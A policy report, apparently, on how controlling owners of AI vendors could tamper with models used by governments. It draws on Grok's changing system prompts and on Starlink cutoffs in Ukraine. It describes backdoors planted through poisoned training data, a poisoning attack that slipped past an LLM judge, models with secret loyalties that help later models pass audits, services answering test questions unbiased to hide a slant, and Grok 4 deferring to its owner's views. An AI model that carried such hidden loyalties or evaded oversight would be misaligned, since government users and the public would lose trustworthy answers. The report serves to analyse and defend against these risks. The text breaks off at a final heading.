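# Protecting government AI systems from tampering by the vendor's controlling owner

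## How a controlling owner could change a model the government uses

Governments buy much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies, usually as large language models, which write text in response to requests. Officials use them to summarise files, draft letters, write software and compare options. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites Ernst & Young figures in which 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. The US Department of Defense alone went from 254 AI contracts to 657 in the year to August 2023.

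Vendors can alter most of the AI services that governments use, and at several vendors one person or a small group controls the company. Such a controlling owner has enough votes or legal power to direct management, whatever their share of the company's capital. Owner tampering is a change to a model's behaviour or availability that the controlling owner orders for their own ends without the government customer's agreement. The owner does not need to break in, because employees can carry out the order with access they already have.

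### Control without most of the capital

A share in a company normally carries a claim on its profits and a vote. Companies can separate the two by issuing several classes of share. Founders and insiders commonly hold super-voting shares with 10 or even 20 votes each, while ordinary shareholders get one vote per share, as Fortune (2026) described in a report on SpaceX's plans to sell shares. If all shares have the same claim on profits and the insiders' shares carry ten votes, the insiders outvote everyone else once they own more than one share in eleven, about 9% of the capital.

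Alphabet, the parent of Google, which makes the Gemini models, has three classes of stock. Class A carries one vote a share, Class B ten and Class C none. According to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), on April 22, 2026 it had 5,824 million Class A shares, 836 million Class B shares and 5,456 million Class C shares. Class B therefore has 58.9% of the votes with 6.9% of the shares, and about 710 million Class B shares, under 6% of all shares, are enough for a majority. The founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52% of the votes and own less than 11% of the stock, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI.

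Elon Musk's hold on SpaceX is firmer. SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. In the filing for its share sale that May, as investingLive (2026) reported, Musk had 12.3% of the one-vote shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote shares, or 85.1% of all votes. Fortune (2026) covered an investors' letter that put his stake at 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. Under the terms in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board by themselves. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so he cannot be removed from either post without his own vote. Meta has super-voting shares too, and its founder Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.

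OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation is a controlling owner because it appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it held only 26% of the equity when this arrangement took effect in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft. No individual holds the Foundation's power outright, but its board overlaps almost completely with the operating company's, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Sam Altman, the chief executive.

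A government that buys from Anthropic is dealing with a small controlling group under a partial check. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by a company of its seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects most of the directors. Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the split of the public vote, and that it lapses once the number of founders remaining has been below three for 90 days. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

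Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, have one class of common stock, and no holder comes near a majority. Their executives could still order a change for bad reasons, but they answer to a board that no single shareholder can replace. New vendors may well look more like SpaceX than Microsoft. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

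### One question through a hosted model

A hosted model runs on servers that the vendor or its cloud partner controls, and the customer uses it over a network. For example, an official in a communications ministry might ask such a model to compare three bids for a rural broadband contract, one of them from a company that belongs to the vendor's controlling owner. The question would go to those servers like any other.

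The service first checks the ministry's account, and at this step the vendor can refuse access, cut the ministry's quota or close the account. Many services run several models behind one product name, so routing software then picks one, and the vendor could have it send this ministry's requests to a weaker or altered model. Separate programs called filters screen the request on its way in and the draft answer on its way out. A new filter rule might remove any passage about the favoured bidder's past outages.

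Next, the service places the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language, before the official's question. The operator can change these instructions without retraining the model. One extra sentence telling the model to treat complaints about the bidder as unreliable could bias the comparison in the bidder's favor. If the model searches for information, it relies on what its search tool returns, and the vendor can make that tool rank a newspaper lower or leave out a regulator's database. The model would then accurately summarize search results that the vendor had altered.

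The owner could also corrupt the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main way to do this. The data can enter during pre-training, when the model learns from a very large amount of text, or during post-training, when the developer refines its behaviour with smaller and mostly private data sets. Very little poisoned data may be enough. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. In the bid example, the trigger could be the bidder's name.

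Tampering with post-training generally requires inside access, which an owner has. That access also lets the owner see the data filters and write examples that pass them. In Phantom Transfer, an attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a language model acting as judge failed to filter out the bad examples even though it had been told exactly how the poisoning worked and what behaviour it produced. More crudely, an owner could train an altered copy separately and swap it for the real model. A checksum, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, would expose the swap to anyone who had the original fingerprint and could check it against the file in use.

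Routine updates can include any of these changes. An approved version is the exact combination of weights, system prompt, filters and software that a government has tested and accepted. The vendor could replace part of it the same afternoon the government accepts it. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates for a large hosted service.

| Point of interference | Time to take effect | Trace at the vendor | What the customer can see |
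| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data and weights | Months through pre-training; days or weeks through post-training; minutes for a swap | Data sets, training logs, saved copies of the model, changed checksum | Different answers, if a test happens to hit the altered behaviour |
| System prompt | Minutes | Edit history | Usually only a shift in tone or emphasis |
| Search sources | Minutes to hours | Index and ranking settings | Different citations, over many queries |
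| Filters | Minutes for a rule; days for a newly trained filter | Rule history, logs of blocked text | Refusals; omissions are harder to notice |
| Routing | Minutes | Configuration history, request logs | Often nothing, if the product name stays the same |
| Updates | Hours to weeks, on the vendor's schedule | Release records | A version number, if the vendor changes it |
| Access | Minutes | Account records | An outage at once; a reduced quota more slowly |

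Nearly all of the useful evidence is in the third column, in records that the vendor keeps. Banerjee and Aarne rank direct edits to the weights as a lesser danger because developers routinely save copies of a model during training, and comparing the model with those copies can reveal a clumsy edit. This is much less reassuring for a ministry that cannot see the copies than for a vendor worried about intruders.

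A hosted service leaves the customer exposed to every method in the table at all times. An isolated deployment instead runs a copy of the model on a network that the vendor cannot reach from outside, so the vendor can no longer edit the prompt, change a filter, reroute a request or switch the service off remotely. New versions arrive as packages, which the customer can test before installing or decline to install. Isolation does not protect against anything already in the weights at delivery, and the vendor can still withhold the next version.

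### Why the usual defences miss an owner

Security teams plan for hackers, who have no right to be in the system, and for rogue employees, who have access but break company rules. The vendor has every reason to stop both, but it can't be counted on to stop a controlling owner who orders a change to the model. The order may be entirely lawful inside the company, because management has the authority to direct the product, even if the change breaches the contract with the government. The engineer who receives the order may see nothing odd in it. An engineer who does would have to raise it with the security chief, the lawyers or the head of compliance, who all answer, directly or indirectly, to the owner.

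Banerjee and Aarne make a similar point about executives in general. Senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews of that access. Criminal liability is also uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to use the US computer-fraud statute against insiders where no foreign government is involved, but to their knowledge no court has tested it against an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access. An employee acting on the owner's instructions would presumably be an even harder case.

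### The argument that company leaders are the likeliest source

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most developed version of this worry. It looks beyond procurement at how a small group could use AI to seize a state. One route is what the paper calls secret loyalties, where an AI system is trained to covertly advance one party's interests while appearing to behave normally. The paper compares such a system to a human spy.

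An official, a senior employee or a foreign power might plant a secret loyalty in a model, but the most likely source is probably an executive at a leading AI company. Executives already have great power over their companies and can demand unmonitored access to the strongest models. At present, training a model takes many people, some of whom would notice the tampering, but this protection will weaken as AI systems take over the research. A chief executive could have obedient AI systems plant the loyalty, and the first models to carry it could then pass it on to the models they help build. Outside auditors might miss it because their tools were weaker than the company's, or because the company had not given them enough access to the model's internals and training data. Testing a model when the government buys it may therefore be too late, since the models that built it could already be compromised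 and helping it pass the tests.

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that having 10% of military systems loyal to the owner could be enough for a coup if the other 90% stood idle during the crisis.

According to the April 2025 paper, inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult, and its scenarios would require far more advanced AI than existed then. The paper also allowed that detection would improve, and auditors have since had some success at finding planted objectives in experiments. But the difficulty of insertion comes mainly from the amount of human work involved, so it decreases as a vendor automates more of that work.

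Banerjee and Aarne rank the likely attackers differently. They consider nation-states the most likely, citing motive, money and a record of sabotage against nuclear and industrial systems. They rate insiders "moderately likely" and say executives deserve particular scrutiny. The two rankings conflict less than they seem to, because Banerjee and Aarne cover every kind of attack on a model's integrity, including crude ones from outside, while Davidson and his co-authors ask who could plant a lasting loyalty and get away with it. Even if foreign states try more often, a government buyer's existing security rules were written with those states in mind and may not address a vendor's own executives.

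The simpler forms of owner tampering do not require advanced AI. Anyone with the right permissions can already edit a system prompt.

### What does not count as tampering

Vendors change their models constantly, and most changes that annoy a customer are innocent. If the broadband comparison gets worse because the vendor moved all its customers to a cheaper model, that is an ordinary product decision. It may breach the contract, and the owner may profit from it, but the vendor had commercial reasons and could announce the change without embarrassment. It would be tampering if the vendor made the same switch for one ministry because the owner wanted to punish that ministry.

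A vendor's terms may openly prohibit some uses of its model, such as mass surveillance. This is not tampering, because the government can read the clause, argue about it or buy from another vendor. The limit would become tampering if the owner enforced an unwritten version of it, or imposed a new one during a contract to gain leverage in another dispute.

Honest mistakes are the hardest to distinguish from tampering because the output can be identical. A badly worded instruction and a malicious one may both produce a slanted answer, and a vendor caught with either will prefer to call it an error. People outside xAI have faced this difficulty after changes to Grok's instructions. Telling the two apart requires knowing who ordered the change and why, which a customer can seldom establish. A contract that covers all unapproved changes, whatever their motive, is therefore more practical than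 one that covers only tampering.

### What already restrains owners

Owners arguably have enough reasons not to tamper with their models. A vendor whose tampering was exposed could lose government and private customers to rivals. Banerjee and Aarne accept that companies have a reputational interest in preventing corrupted models, and they think market forces already give companies enough reason to keep their systems available, since an outage immediately reduces revenue. Investors also do not seem to have suffered under controlling owners. Lichtenberg reports data from Ritter, going back to 1980, in which shares of technology companies with two classes of stock outperformed similar shares by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after the companies went public.

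Directors also have duties, and some of the procedures for upholding them work. Alphabet's audit committee must approve or reject transactions in which a director, an executive or a large shareholder has a material interest, and a member with a stake in the deal must stay out of the decision. According to the company's 2026 proxy statement (Alphabet (2026)), the committee reviewed even the rent on hangar space that Alphabet licenses to a firm linked to Brin, about $8.4 million over fifteen months.

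But that policy covers transactions, and an edit to a system prompt is not a transaction. OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but that would be of little use against a quiet change in how a released model discusses one bidder. Shareholders who suspect a breach of duty may also struggle to bring a case. According to the reporter Echo Wang, SpaceX's filing contains provisions that could limit certain legal claims and force disputes into arbitration.

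A formal power to dismiss the person in charge also guarantees little. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. Altman returned even though he had no super-voting shares to protect him. The episode suggests that staff can have more power than a board, which is somewhat reassuring, but in this case they used it to bring the chief executive back.

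Reputation restrains an owner partly because a scandal would lower the value of the owner's shares. Super-voting stock weakens this restraint by letting an owner keep control with a smaller stake. When Alphabet loses a dollar of value, Page and Brin together bear less than 11 cents of it. Anthropic's founders could each give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over the controlling vote. Musk, with 42% of SpaceX's equity by the investors' count, has far more to lose, unless the tampering helps another of his interests more than it hurts his SpaceX stake. Cutting off a ministry would be in the news the next day, but a sentence added to a system prompt may never be discovered, in which case the share price would not react to it.

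## Grok: a chatbot's changing instructions and its sale to the US government

Grok is a chatbot developed by xAI, which Elon Musk controls. It replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, and xAI sells other versions of it to businesses and the US government. During 2025 the public version's answers changed several times on subjects that matter to Musk, and users noticed often enough that the changes are unusually well documented. These episodes affected X users rather than a government customer, so they are not owner tampering as this report uses the term. But xAI changed the answers with controls that a vendor could also use against a ministry, and outsiders struggled to find out who had ordered the changes.

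### February 2025: an instruction to ignore critical sources

xAI released Grok 3 in the week of February 17, 2025. When users asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it named Musk and Donald Trump. Within days, several users found a new line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

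Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real. He blamed a former OpenAI employee who, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture and had made the change without asking anyone. He wrote that Musk "was not involved at any point". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the first reports appeared on February 23 and xAI had reversed the change by the next day. Grok 3 was about a week old, so the instruction could have shaped its answers for about a week at most.

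Babuschkin took the quick discovery as proof that leaving the prompts open to users worked. The Decoder pointed out that the same prompt instructed Grok never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep the prompt out of ordinary replies. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change the prompt without review, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. If Babuschkin's account is right, one employee could rewrite the instructions of the company's main product. Alternatively, someone senior may have wanted the change and a subordinate took the blame. No public evidence supports that version, but outsiders can rule it out only by trusting the company's account.

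In April The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 had both stopped naming Musk and Trump when asked who spreads the most misinformation. They now replied that the biggest spreader was hard to identify, even when the reporter rephrased the question. According to xAI, the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the company may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output probabilities, and reports that Babuschkin answered a call for openness about such controls with "Good point". Retraining for another purpose might have had the same effect. In either case, users could not have found the cause by reading the whole prompt.

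### May 2025: the "unauthorized modification"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. For several hours, the bot brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had often promoted, in replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the number of times HBO had renamed its streaming service. New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the behaviour first, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it.

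xAI's explanation came two days later. It said that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, had violated internal policies and had got around the existing review process. The company did not identify the person responsible. Grok itself, when users asked, produced what it presented as the instruction, but language models often invent such things, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* warns.

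The edit may have had side effects. On May 15 Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, calling it a number from "mainstream" sources that someone might have manipulated for political reasons. The Decoder guessed that a general instruction to distrust mainstream narratives had affected a subject its author never had in mind. By May 21 Grok was again using standard academic sources for both topics.

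xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised three remedies. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, add checks so that employees could not edit a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. In July members of Congress wanted to know which checks the company had in fact introduced, and put the question to it in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper.

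### July 2025: "politically incorrect" answers

xAI made the next change openly. In June, a user had complained that Grok was too progressive because it described right-wing political violence in the United States as tending to be deadlier. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On July 4, he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. According to PolitiFact, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt that weekend, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated.

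xAI blamed no rogue employee this time, and anyone could read the new wording on GitHub. Whether Musk wrote it, asked for it or merely approved of it remained unclear, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

Late on July 7 a separate software update went live, and the next day Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the update had changed code upstream of the bot, which pulled in old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. xAI's engineers ran experiments to find the lines responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another instructed it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and a third instructed it to reply like a human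 and stay engaging. According to xAI, these lines together led the bot to echo extremist posts in the same thread. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then apologised, removed the old code, restructured the system and published a new prompt.

Musk first blamed users, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces a July 12 post in which he wrote, "Spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt". The post is the most direct evidence that the controlling owner personally worked on the instructions. However, Musk was openly trying to repair Grok, avoiding both a left-wing version and a Nazi one, and the post does not show that he made the earlier edits.

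WUSF (2025) described the exchange that most clearly links Musk's wishes to a change in Grok's answers. A user asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilization was, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk was displeased and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of Musk's.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 in the same week as the apology, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, with a one-word answer. The log of the model's reasoning showed a search of X for Musk's own posts on the subject, after which it answered "Israel".

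Nobody is known to have ordered this. The system prompt did not mention Musk's opinions and told the model to consult sources representing all sides on contentious topics. Willison's explanation, which The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) found the most likely, is that the model had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it used his views as a guide when asked for its own. The behaviour depended on wording. Asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, produced a longer answer with a range of sources. In a test by the news agency AFP, which SpaceDaily carried, Grok consulted Musk's posts on some questions but not on most.

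xAI broadly agreed with Willison's explanation. On July 13 it added a note to the prompt saying that this was not the policy it wanted and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. Two days later it told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, a line that Willison (2025) found in the published files. The prompt fix thus came within about a week of the launch.

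Grok later told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and could beat the boxer Mike Tyson, according to Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*. Musk blamed users for manipulating it with adversarial prompts. The replies disappeared from X, and xAI edited the published prompt again, this time to limit Grok's use of old posts by Musk and the company as sources.

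The Grok 4 episode is in some ways more troubling for a government buyer than a planted instruction, because a model can favour its owner without anyone asking it to, and an inspector who read the prompt would have found nothing wrong.

### What the New York Times test measured

In 2025 the New York Times tried to measure how much Grok's successive system prompts affected its answers. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They sent the questions through Grok's API, the interface that other software uses to send requests to the model, and attached the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, which recreated Grok's earlier behaviour. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method and several of the answers.

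Asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the prompt of May 16. Under the prompt of July 6, which invited politically incorrect claims, it answered that, according to data and analysis, the left was associated with more violent incidents. The prompt of July 11 told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly. According to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData, by then more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right compared with the earlier version, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. On July 15 xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

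The questions stayed the same while the prompts changed, so this is good evidence that a few sentences can shift a model's political answers within days and without retraining. The shift was uneven, though, and on social issues the answers moved in the opposite direction. An owner who edits only the prompt has to work against whatever the model learned in training. On July 12, Musk complained that too much "garbage" was coming in through the underlying model and promised a better-trained one.

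The test cannot show who ordered the edits. Several followed Musk's public complaints, so his influence is very likely, but the same pattern would appear whether engineers were following an instruction or trying to please him. A move to the right also doesn't make an answer less accurate, and many survey questions have no correct answer. The 41 questions did not cover procurement, logistics or intelligence work. Because the reporters varied only the system prompt, they could not have detected a change to the model's weights, like the one The Decoder suspected in April.

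xAI's version for businesses, which appears in the results as "Unprompted Grok", runs without the editorial instructions that it gives the public bot. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is fairly reassuring for a government, which would presumably buy something closer to the business version than to the bot on X. It suggests that most of the political slant came from the prompt, and that xAI can leave it out. But xAI could also add a prompt to the business version whenever it chose to, and the test did not ask how that version treats questions about Musk's own companies.

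### The government as a customer

The US Department of Defense announced xAI as a supplier within a week of Grok's "MechaHitler" posts of July 8. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported on July 15 that the department had picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work, under contracts worth up to $200 million each. The timing suggests that a vendor may not lose government customers over a public scandal. The Pentagon may have settled the award before the posts, but it still announced it afterward.

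Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged the award in September. Her letter, which her office summarised in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok* (2025), cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said that the xAI contract "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. Warren also saw no sign that the contract limited how Musk could use data about national security or about his competitors. She asked the department five things:

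- whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government;
- whether it had gone through a review by DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Musk had led;
- what work xAI would do;
- how the department planned to use Grok;
- who would be accountable for failures.

None of these addresses who could change the model after the Pentagon had accepted it, a gap that a later draft federal contract clause is meant to fill.

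Civilian agencies got access the same month. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal procurement, agreed to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents each over 18 months. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the GSA regarded Grok as too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, and that the concerns had reached its head, Ed Forst. Several officials also thought it more vulnerable than rival models to data poisoning. Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk's Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* relays these findings and adds that military officials had strongly preferred Anthropic's Claude until the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use. The reported doubts were about Grok's susceptibility to manipulation in general, not about its owner.

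By June 2026, US forces had used Grok in war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, stated under oath that what he called the "Grok Gov Model" had enabled US forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in Iran within 96 hours. He also listed planning, reports, logistics forecasts, personnel management and medical supply among its uses (Fields, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*).

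Stanley made the statement in a court case in which the civil rights organisation NAACP accuses xAI of illegally polluting the air around a data centre near Memphis. The government wants the judge to dismiss the case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran*), which gave the Pentagon a reason to stress how much it needed Grok. The quoted passages don't make clear whether Grok chose targets, ranked them or mainly sped up the paperwork. Still, the statement is sworn testimony from the official in charge, and it places Grok close to decisions where a distorted answer could kill people.

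On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its internal portal for commercial AI, which until then had offered only Google's Gemini. The portal had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Starshield AI, which shares its name with SpaceX's satellite business for governments, supplies Grok on the portal.

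The Pentagon suggested several uses for Grok, including market research for acquisition staff, the officials who handle purchasing. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, sells the Pentagon rocket launches and Starlink satellite service. An acquisition officer could therefore ask Grok to assess a market in which its owner is a bidder, so the situation in the previous section's broadband example could arise in a real department.

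### How separate the government version is

The government uses a different version of Grok from the one that replies to people on X. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, refers to "approved versions" of the models, and Stanley described functions tailored to military work. Grok for Government is also accredited at Impact Level 5, which, according to Jamison (2026) in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, covers controlled unclassified information. This is sensitive material that the government keeps from the public but does not classify.

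The accreditation mainly covers the protection of data in the cloud where the service runs, which makes it harder for a stranger to read what an officer types. It does not establish whether the government version has the same weights as the public one, who can edit its system prompt, or whether the Pentagon must approve each update before it takes effect. Approval would be a much stronger assurance if it applied to a specific, fixed version than if it applied to a product name whose contents Starshield AI may replace.

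The government probably uses more than one deployment of Grok. Stanley's statement predates the launch on GenAI.mil by more than two months, so the model used in the Iran strikes must have run somewhere else. Targeting work would also normally need a classified network. Stanley called xAI's Colossus 2 data centre "vital" to national security missions. If it only trains new versions, the Pentagon depends on xAI for updates. If it also runs the government model, xAI could interfere with answers or cut off service from its own premises.

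No public evidence, including reporting since the launch on GenAI.mil, shows that anyone has tampered with the government version of Grok. The main news since then came on October 29, 2026, when senior Democrats demanded that Trump preserve all official conversations with AI chatbots (15min, *Ar Baltieji rūmai prašo DI formuoti politiką*). The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* (Kimmins, 2026) focused on his use of Grok. The demand included no allegation of tampering, but saved conversations would help anyone who later wanted to check for it, because they record what the model answered on a given day.

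The lack of evidence is less reassuring than it seems. Thousands of people were testing the public chatbot at any moment, including journalists and programmers keen to embarrass its owner. Outsiders were the first to report the February instruction, the May edit and Grok 4's searches. Only people with Pentagon accounts can use the version on GenAI.mil, and most of them use it for routine work such as writing documents rather than to test it.

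### xAI's remedies against an order from the owner

Publishing the prompts let outsiders read the July instructions within days and let Willison quote the exact line xAI added to stop Grok 4 from deferring to Musk. But the prompt on GitHub is a copy, and readers have to trust that the running system uses the same text. On July 7, old instructions reached the bot through a different piece of code. The published files also contain nothing about weights, filters or the ranking of search results. Musk could end publication, or have xAI leave one line out of the public copy. A military prompt would probably stay private anyway, because it may contain operational details.

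Reviewing edits is a sensible safeguard against people like the employee Babuschkin described in February and whoever evaded the process in May. It does little against an order from Musk, because the reviewers work for him and his approval would make the same edit authorized. An honest reviewer could refuse or resign, and a written record of who approved the edit might deter some owners, but xAI has not said that anyone outside the company must agree to a change.

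xAI's monitoring team faced its first serious test less than two months after the company promised it. According to xAI's timeline, staff saw Grok's offensive posts on the morning of July 8, but the update stayed live until about 3 p.m., at least three hours later. That was a slow response to a bot publicly praising Hitler, which the company plainly did not want. If Musk had ordered a slight preference for SpaceX in procurement answers, the monitors would either be unaware of it or understand that they should not report it.

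These controls would be more effective if the Pentagon held some of them itself. It could keep its own copy of the approved prompt, require proof that the running service uses it, and have the right to refuse edits. Its staff could also use the Times's method and ask Grok a fixed set of questions after every update, including questions about SpaceX and its competitors. They could easily compare the answers with those from Gemini and ChatGPT, which are available on the same portal, GenAI.mil. However, Starshield AI may be able to see the test questions, and an owner who wanted to hide a bias could have the service give unbiased answers to them.

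## Starlink in Ukraine: an owner's decisions and the Pentagon's contract response

Outsiders have had to infer Musk's influence on Grok from public complaints and the dates of edits. His decisions about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, are easier to trace, and some of them affected Ukraine's army during the war. Starlink resembles a hosted model in that the customer holds only a dish, called a terminal, and SpaceX runs the rest. The company can start or stop service to one terminal, to a whole area, or to any terminal moving above a certain speed.

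Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink after Russia's invasion in February 2022. According to The Daily Star's *SpaceX's Starlink wins Pentagon contract for satellite services to Ukraine*, private donations and a contract with a US foreign aid agency paid for the service before the Pentagon began paying part of the cost in 2023.

### Crimea: a refusal first reported as a shutdown

In September 2023, the Washington Post published an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. It described how Ukraine had tried the year before to attack the Russian fleet near Crimea with naval drones that relied on Starlink. According to the extract, which Snopes (2023) reproduced in part, Musk decided that the attack could be a disaster for the world and secretly had his engineers turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. The drones then "lost connectivity and washed ashore harmlessly".

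Musk immediately objected that coverage in those regions had never been active and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything", as quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. He said government authorities had sent an emergency request to switch it on so that Ukraine could sink most of the Russian fleet at anchor. According to ABC17 News, he said he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

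Isaacson accepted the correction. He wrote that the Ukrainians had believed coverage extended to Crimea, and that Musk did not enable it when they asked. In a post that Fortune (2023) printed, Isaacson explained that he had mistakenly thought Musk first set the policy on the night of the attack, whereas Musk now said it was already in place. CNN and the Washington Post corrected their reports.

The corrected version is probably right, but it relies heavily on Musk's own word about when he set the policy. In both versions, the owner of a private company judged a military operation too dangerous and withheld a service it needed. In the corrected version, however, he did not cut off service that Ukraine already had.

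### The reported order of September 2022

The second episode from 2022 is more serious, if the reporting is accurate. On July 25, 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage during Ukraine's counteroffensive in late September 2022. According to the reprint in The Daily Asian Age, *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer at SpaceX's California offices to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a region Ukraine was trying to retake. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia* names the engineer as Michael Nicolls, who reportedly told colleagues, "We have to do this."

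Troops lost communications, surveillance drones stopped transmitting, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that an attempt to encircle Russian positions in Beryslav, east of the city of Kherson, failed as a result. Ukraine later recaptured both places, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*, so the outage delayed the counteroffensive but did not stop it. Musk reportedly feared that Russia would respond to further losses with nuclear weapons, according to Ukrainian News' *Musk ordered to shut down Starlink in Ukraine during 2022 counteroffensive*.

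SpaceX told Reuters that the news agency's reporting was inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong. No document containing the order is public. The outages alone would not prove that an order was given, because troops advancing into occupied territory could have moved beyond the area where SpaceX had enabled service. The case for a deliberate cut therefore depends on the three anonymous sources, who specified who gave the order and who received it.

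If the accounts are right, the owner told a senior employee to change the service, staff did it with their ordinary access, and the army using it had to work out during a battle why its equipment had stopped working. This is very close to what a government AI customer should fear.

### What the Pentagon bought in 2023

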